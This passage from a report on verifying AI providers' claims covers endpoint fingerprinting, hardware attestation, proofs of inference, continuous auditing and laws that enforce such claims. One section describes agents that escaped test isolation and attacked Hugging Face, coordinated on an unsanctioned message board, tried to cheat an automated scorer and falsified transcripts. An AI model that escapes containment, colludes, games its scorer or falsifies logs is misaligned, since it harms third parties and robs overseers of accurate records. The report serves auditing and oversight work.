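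In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as watermarking the model's text or quantising the model. Quantising stores each weight with less precision, which makes a model cheaper to run but can make it slightly worse.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each one model served by one company) across nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Even after they lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and accepted copies at two common levels of precision as faithful, 11 endpoints failed. Some endpoints' outputs differed more from those of Meta's weights than an entirely different model's would have. Each audit cost less than $1.

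A failed test doesn't show what the company did. The company may have quantised the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in its settings. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test. The researchers disclosed this in the paper and published their code and data so that others can check the work.

### A small example with its error rates

Chauvin and colleagues found a cheaper method. They look for short prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to produce either of two tokens, even at its lowest randomness setting. A tiny change to the weights can make one token clearly more likely, so these prompts can reveal very small changes to the model.

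Suppose Larkfield finds a prompt that its model answers with "red" half the time and "blue" half the time. It sends the prompt ten times on launch day and ten times today, and raises an alarm if a word appears in only one set of answers.

- **False alarm:** If the model hasn't changed, the chance that all ten answers in one set are the same word is 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%. This could happen in either set, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.4%.
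- **Missed change:** If the model has changed and now always answers "red", Larkfield misses the change only if its ten launch-day answers were also all "red". The chance of that is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%.

The false-alarm rate for a single test is low, but if both words appeared on launch day and Larkfield collects ten new answers every day for a year, it has about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. It should repeat the test before acting on an alarm, because the chance of two false results in a row on a given day is 1 in 262,144. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem by adding up the evidence from successive tests and declaring a change only when the total passes a threshold.

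The example also works only if the unchanged model gives both answers about equally often. If it answers "red" 90% of the time, about 35% of ten-answer samples will contain no "blue", and the test will raise too many false alarms to be useful. In practice, Chauvin and colleagues compare how often each answer appears and average the result over five prompts.

### What testers have found

Chauvin and colleagues used their method on 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint, but the researchers had deliberately chosen cheap endpoints.

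Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next token and contain much more information than the text. An earlier study, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), used them to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. It detected 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and the other two didn't answer. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

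The most worrying results come from unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints at three popular resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API, but about 37% through each reseller. The researchers don't extend these figures to other resellers, but the hospital should still ask its triage supplier where it buys access to its model.

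### Why a result can mislead

The first difficulty with closed models is that nobody outside the provider has a copy of the weights to use as a reference. A customer who buys from a reseller can compare against the provider's official API instead. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* to test current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They sent five multiple-choice prompts 50 times each, at a cost of $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

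Larkfield buys directly from its provider, so the official API is the service it needs to test. Larkfield can only compare the API's current answers with earlier ones, which would reveal a change since launch.

Hardware and software also affect the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues turned off the random choice of words and sent 100 prompts to several API services and to their own copies of the same two models. The services' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The change was real, but it wasn't evidence that Parasail had replaced the model.

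An honest provider can also fail a test by changing a setting. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, studied coding assistants, whose providers may switch a model's reasoning mode or edit its system prompt. When they compared honest services running one model against a single reference configuration, they wrongly accused the provider in 68.6% of audits. The rate fell to 1.4% when they compared the services against all nine configurations the provider was allowed to use.

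Collecting more answers made the single-reference test less reliable, because a larger sample makes harmless differences easier to detect. When Lu and colleagues collected four times as much data, the average rate of false accusations across six test settings rose from 23.7% to 37.0%. Larkfield should therefore get a list of permitted configurations from its provider before it treats a failed test as a breach.

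Small changes are hard to detect from text. Cai and colleagues trained software to distinguish the writing of quantised models from that of the originals, but it was right about half the time, no better than chance. When they tried the 2024 test on a mixture in which a quantised model supplied only a fifth of the answers, it raised an alarm about as often as it would have for an unchanged model. The newer methods are more sensitive but can still be slow. Leshin and colleagues needed 14,400 short requests, in 18 rounds of 800, to detect a slight change in a model's randomness setting.

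A provider might treat test requests differently from ordinary ones. A customer can't rule this out from outside, so a passed test is better evidence against an accidental change than against deliberate deception.

### Trusted hardware

A provider could instead supply proof from its own servers. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the server's administrator can't read or alter. The processor can then report to a customer what is running there, a process called remote attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

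1. The processor calculates a hash of the software and settings as they load. This hash is called a measurement.
2. The customer sends a new random number.
3. The processor signs the measurement together with that number, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The number shows that the report isn't an old one.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expected.

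The same method can cover the model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) presents a system in which the software hashes the model's weights once at start-up and the hardware signs the result. A second signed record links each answer to the model, the system prompt and the input. Unlike a file signature, these records could show an API customer which model produced each answer, if the customer knows the correct hash.

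The performance loss from confidential computing depends on the equipment and on what the tester measures. On NVIDIA's H100 chip, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that customers wait about 21% to 30% longer for an answer. Cai and colleagues found that the same type of chip lost less than 3% of its total output when it handled 64 requests at once. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports an output loss of about 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so the lower figure should be independently confirmed.

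Cost is therefore probably not the main obstacle. *Beyond Training* (September 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that cloud companies already rent out suitable hardware, but that none of the four vendors it examined offered attestation through its model API. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such service. The survey estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required attestation.

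Customers would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer to design the isolation well and to protect its signing keys. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless. Someone also has to audit the source code to see what it does, and confirm that it produces the measured program. A provider that keeps its code secret could let an auditor do this and publish only the approved measurement.

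### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then sends a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. The customer can check the proof much faster than the provider can create it. A "zero-knowledge" proof also keeps the weights secret, which a closed provider would insist on.

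These proofs are still slow to create but have improved quickly. An older system, zkLLM, takes 388.3 seconds to prove one run of a small model with 7 billion weights, and the customer needs 2.36 seconds to check the proof, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

*Sable* (2026) reports a proving time per weight and token that is 40 to 64 times shorter, partly because it used a faster chip. At that speed, proving 1,000 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights would take roughly 15 to 25 seconds. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, but a rival system, FlashProve, does, with a similar proving time per weight in use. Its successor, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), ties every proof to weights that the provider fixed at publication.

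The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI* is much faster. The provider needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to its calculation, and the customer checks a proof of about 3.4 megabytes in 12 milliseconds. However, each proof covers only one path through the model's calculation, so it gives less certainty than a full proof. It also reveals the weights along that path, which a closed provider may refuse to disclose.

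For now, proving a random sample of answers is more realistic for a provider than proving all of them. Larkfield would also need evidence that the committed weights belong to the version the provider tested, because a proof, like a signature, can be valid even when the model is corrupted.

### What outsiders can and can't check

Outside tests can provide evidence on several requests in the guidelines:

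| Request | What an outsider can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned APIs | Compare answers from a named version with answers stored earlier | Why the answers changed |
| Notice of updates | Compare the date of a detected change with the provider's announcements | Whether there were changes too small to detect |
| Protection against attacks through the API | With the provider's permission, send requests faster and faster until the API refuses them | Whether the limit would stop a patient attacker |
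| A vulnerability disclosure policy | Find the policy and check that its contact details work | Whether the provider fixes the flaws people report |

The third row needs care because ETSI gives rate limits only as an example. A provider without a strict limit may have another control that works just as well, so the tester should ask about this before recording a failure.

Outside tests can't check how the provider protects its weights, limits staff access or handles its training data, so an auditor still has to check those. An outsider may occasionally learn of a failure, for instance if stolen weights appear online, but can't tell a provider with poor security and no known thefts from one with excellent security.

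## Keeping a finding current and acting on failure

Suppose an auditor gets access to the AI company behind the triage software and correctly finds that only six people can copy the model's weights. If the company moves the weights to a new data centre the following week, the finding may no longer be true, but the hospital could not tell that from the auditor's report.

### Why findings expire

Many changes to an AI product happen without a new release, and the product's name and version number may stay the same. In one afternoon, the triage supplier can rewrite its system prompt, loosen a filter that was blocking harmless questions, or let the model look up patients' appointments. The model provider can replace the model or change its routing, the rules that decide which model answers which request. When a live system gradually moves away from its approved settings, engineers call it configuration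 drift.

An audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important condition fails. Because management habits change more slowly than settings, they recommend reviewing habits in depth periodically and monitoring settings automatically, with extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

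An assumption can also be false from the start. In 2026, Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular ran hacking exercises on machines they believed had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the machines online, and neither company knew until additional monitoring revealed it, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The models reached real organisations in three incidents, the earliest in April. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic found the incidents in July by reviewing more than 141,000 past runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. Two of the three organisations had not noticed. An auditor who read the test plan that spring might have recorded "no internet access" as a fact. A daily attempt to connect from one of the machines could have exposed the mistake.

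### ETSI's method for continuous assessment

In January 2026, ETSI published a method for keeping conclusions up to date, TS 104 008. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) covers accuracy, bias and other qualities as well as security. It is separate from EN 304 223, but a company could use it to track whether it meets that standard. For example, the triage supplier could apply it to changes in its system prompt:

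1. **Scoping.** The supplier lists the requirements its product must meet and the source of each. It includes EN 304 223's recommendation to log prompt changes, and its own rule that a second engineer approves them.
2. **Turning requirements into measurements.** The supplier identifies the risk that someone will change the live prompt without approval. It decides to compare the live prompt with the last approved version every hour, and sets the pass mark at a 100% match. It also records how long it will keep the results and what could make them unreliable. The hospital reviews this plan before the checks begin.
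3. **Collecting evidence.** Software calculates a hash of the live prompt every hour and stores it.
4. **Analysing it.** The software compares each hash with the approved one and records any mismatch.
5. **Reporting.** The software updates the product's status to compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, with links to the evidence.
6. **Following up.** The supplier corrects the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

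A new round of assessment starts on a schedule, whenever the company deploys a new model, or after a warning sign such as a security anomaly. The company can assess itself or give an outside assessor access to the results. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certification body could renew or revoke using live data.

ETSI illustrates the method with two invented companies. One has an assistant that drafts replies to customers and might leak their personal data. Software scans the assistant's outputs and logs every week and after each deployment. It finds personal data in 0.3% of them, below the limit of 0.5%, so the assistant passes. The other company uses a model to forecast sales. Its live data has drifted too far from its training data, scoring 0.27 on an index with a limit of 0.20. In the report, dated 7 August 2025, the status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)" and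 the company has until 15 August to retrain the model.

The assistant's result shows why a buyer should read the thresholds as well as the status. If the assistant wrote 10,000 replies a day and the scanner flagged personal data at the same rate, it would flag 30 replies a day while the status remained "conformant". Some would be false alarms, which is why the engineers in the example set the limit above zero. But the company under assessment chooses the measurements and the limits, so the hospital should review both before it accepts the plan.

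For products with several suppliers, ETSI lets one company's assessment software read another's results automatically. A lapse at the AI company could then change the triage product's status within minutes. This works only if the AI company runs such an assessment and shares the results. The triage supplier can request this but probably can't insist on it.

### What software can monitor

Software can monitor anything it can compare with an expected value, including the live prompt, the assistant's permissions, the list of accounts with access to the weights, and whether each release has a test report. It can also check that the API still returns the agreed model name, but not that the named model is the one responding.

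People have to review whether the threat model still describes the likely attacks, whether the red team tried hard enough, and whether everyone on the access list needs access. They also have to find out whether managers overrule the security team when a deadline is close. A log may contain the exceptions those managers approved, but usually not the conversations that led to them.

Someone must also check that the monitoring works, because a broken monitor raises no alarms. For the triage product, the supplier could run automated checks every hour, have a person review the exceptions and trigger a harmless test fault every three months, and bring in an outside assessor once a year.

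### When to recheck

The schedule below would suit the triage product. The deadlines are suggestions, and a recipe tool could have longer ones.

| Event | What to recheck | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or a change in routing | Security tests on the finished product | Before patients use it; immediately if the provider gave no warning |
| Change to a prompt or filter | The approval, and tests of the behaviour it affects | Before release |
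| New tool or data access, such as appointments | The threat model, permissions and prompt-injection tests | Before the supplier turns it on |
| Change of model provider or cloud company | Every claim that relied on the old company's evidence | Before the switch |
| Incident at the supplier or a company it depends on | Every finding that relied on the failed control | Start within one working day |
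| Incident at a similar company | Whether the same weakness exists here | Within 30 days |
| New edition of the guideline | Claims whose wording has changed | Within 90 days |
| None of these | All claims | Every 12 months |

### Writing a finding with an expiry date

"The supplier controls changes to its system prompt" is a poor finding because nobody can tell when it stops being true. An assessor could write this instead:

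> On 1 December 2026, we found that a second engineer had approved all 38 changes made to the system prompt of triage product version 4 between 1 June and 30 November 2026, and that the live prompt matched the last approved version. We examined only the live service that the hospital uses, not the model provider or the supplier's test systems. This finding assumes that engineers can change the live prompt only through the version-controlled file, that nobody can edit the file's history, and that the hourly comparison of the live and approved prompts is working. It expires on 1 December 2027, or as soon as an assumption fails. The supplier must tell the hospital within two working days if one does.

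A person or a program should be able to check each assumption. Once the finding expires, the hospital should treat the claim as unknown, not false. The supplier may still be approving every change, but the hospital no longer has good evidence of it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Two incidents in 2026 show how much a customer could have learned from existing assurance. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

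OpenAI invited the evaluation group METR to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents on the board had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

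The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. An auditor who relies on an AI system's logs should therefore check whether the system can alter them.

Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover the damage to OpenAI's own infrastructure or its plans for fixing the problems. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits. It acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in the future influenced some of its judgement calls.

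Before the attack, OpenAI had several forms of independent assurance. It listed a SOC 2 type 2 examination and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covering its API and business versions of ChatGPT, as well as an ISO/IEC 42001 management system for its AI products and models. According to its trust portal, the latest SOC 2 report, which is available to customers, covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. That period ended about a week before the agents began. The scope matters more than the date, because OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) sets out coverage product by product, whereas the attack began in a research environment. Even if all these documents were accurate, a customer might not have been able to tell from them whether OpenAI could contain its test agents.

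Among the relevant guidelines, EN 304 223 requires developers to keep development environments separate using technical controls and to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems. NCSC asks developers to plan for an AI component that behaves unexpectedly and to monitor its behaviour. If OpenAI had claimed that its test agents could not reach the internet, that would have been false. Whether OpenAI also breached a guideline depends on what controls it had and how it managed them, and METR did not assess this.

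The Hugging Face breach seems to show both a failure at OpenAI and a gap in the guidelines. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from the company's own account, that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, which is the strongest sign of poor practice. EN 304 223 requires operators to keep logs but only recommends that they analyse them for anomalies, so a company could meet the requirement and still overlook a warning. The guidelines also deal mostly with outsiders attacking an AI system, and give little specific advice on containing hundreds of agents that work together to attack someone else.

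OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. That may reassure API customers about the products they use, but not about OpenAI's research systems.

### The entry into Anthropic's systems

In October 2026, the cybersecurity start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems through other companies' software. Its researchers were taking part in a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find weaknesses. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the researchers had tried for several days without success before the agents found a way in within 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages.

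Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed data in a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations, and that its own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the entry was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Cathedral presented it as a warning about the security of even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national-security implications and breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. According to Inc. Russia, citing the Washington Post, Alex Stamos,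 security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings, considered them serious and saw a gap in how Anthropic managed its software suppliers.

Before the entry, Anthropic listed SOC 2 type 1 and type 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 certificates for its commercial products. A customer would have had to read the reports to learn whether they covered the sales and human resources systems.

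NCSC expects AI developers to maintain normal cyber security, which includes managing suppliers of office software. But the supply-chain advice from NCSC and ETSI mainly covers components of AI systems, and a payroll application isn't one. The entry is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic broke an AI-specific guideline, though it suggests a weakness in the company's ordinary security. It also shows the value of inviting outsiders to report flaws, which the guidelines encourage.

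If Anthropic were Larkfield's provider, the insurer would still not know who can copy the weights.

### Responding to a failure

When a claim fails verification, the developer usually needs to set a deadline for the correction, name someone responsible for it and test whether it worked. A statement such as "We will improve monitoring" includes none of these. OpenAI plans to protect its research network better, run regular automated security tests, improve its monitoring and centralise its incident response. A customer could ask for a completion date and evidence for each of these improvements.

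Someone other than the engineer who made the correction should test it, using records from after the change. Collecting enough records can be slow. If the triage supplier had released a version without a security test, it would take 59 properly tested releases in a row to restore the confidence that a clean sample of 59 gives. At one release a week, that would take more than a year. The hospital could instead ask the supplier to install a technical block on untested releases. An assessor can test the block in a day.

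Until the correction is ready, the hospital may need a compensating control, a different safeguard against the same harm. For example, if the supplier can't show who can edit the prompt, a nurse could review every recommendation before a patient sees it. The hospital should set an end date for the control. Otherwise it may become permanent, and the supplier will have little reason to finish the correction.

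When no safeguard is good enough, the hospital should restrict or suspend use. After Cathedral's report, Anthropic turned off its own suppliers' affected services until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws (Inc. Russia). The hospital should decide in advance which failures would make it stop using the triage product, because its staff may depend on the product by the time a failure occurs.

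The supplier should also tell affected customers about the failure, and the assessor should tell everyone who received the original finding that it no longer holds. Voluntary disclosure has limits. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic about the incidents the company disclosed in July that it had not released the logs the congressman requested or fully answered most of his questions. METR wants companies to track serious incidents involving AI agents systematically, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results.

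Changing supplier is the most disruptive response, partly because it makes most of the existing evidence useless. The hospital would know nothing about the new supplier's weights or training data and would have to repeat its tests. Changing is still the right choice if the current supplier hid a failure or keeps missing deadlines for a risk that nobody else can reduce.

### Laws that can enforce a published promise

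Besides contracts and the False Claims Act, some other laws can apply to a promise that a developer simply published.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive statements to consumers. It has to show that a statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that mattered to their decision, but not that the company intended to deceive. In 2020, the FTC alleged that the video-call company Zoom had falsely advertised end-to-end encryption. Zoom settled and agreed to run a security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years.

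Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company may be misleading consumers if it advertises that a voluntary code binds it and then breaks a commitment in that code. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect consumers' decisions. "We test every model before release" could be firm and verifiable enough, but "we take security seriously" almost certainly isn't. The directive protects consumers, so the hospital and the insurer would still have to rely on their contracts.

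Three newer regimes apply to the largest AI developers:

| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | How it can give a promise force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers must follow their published safety frameworks; the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 and later amended; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks; the attorney general will be able to seek fines |
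| The EU's general-purpose AI code | Voluntary; the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying AI Act duties since 2 August 2026 | Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which carries fines |

SB 53 comes closest to the guidelines on model weights. A large developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft and alteration, including by its own staff, and how it takes account of recognised standards. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. However, it must report a theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A customer that wants to hear about every theft should have its contract require the developer to report them.

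Developers covered by the RAISE Act will have to report safety incidents to New York within 72 hours. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so anyone relying on either state's law should check that it is still valid.

The EU code differs because signing it is voluntary but the AI Act behind it is binding law. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, whether or not they sign the code. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaking the code would not itself lead to a fine, but evidence that a signatory had ignored the code's security measures would make it harder for that developer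 to defend itself. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

A court may also examine OpenAI's safeguards. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate protections.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover small application builders such as Larkfield and the triage supplier, and the EU code is for companies that provide general-purpose models.
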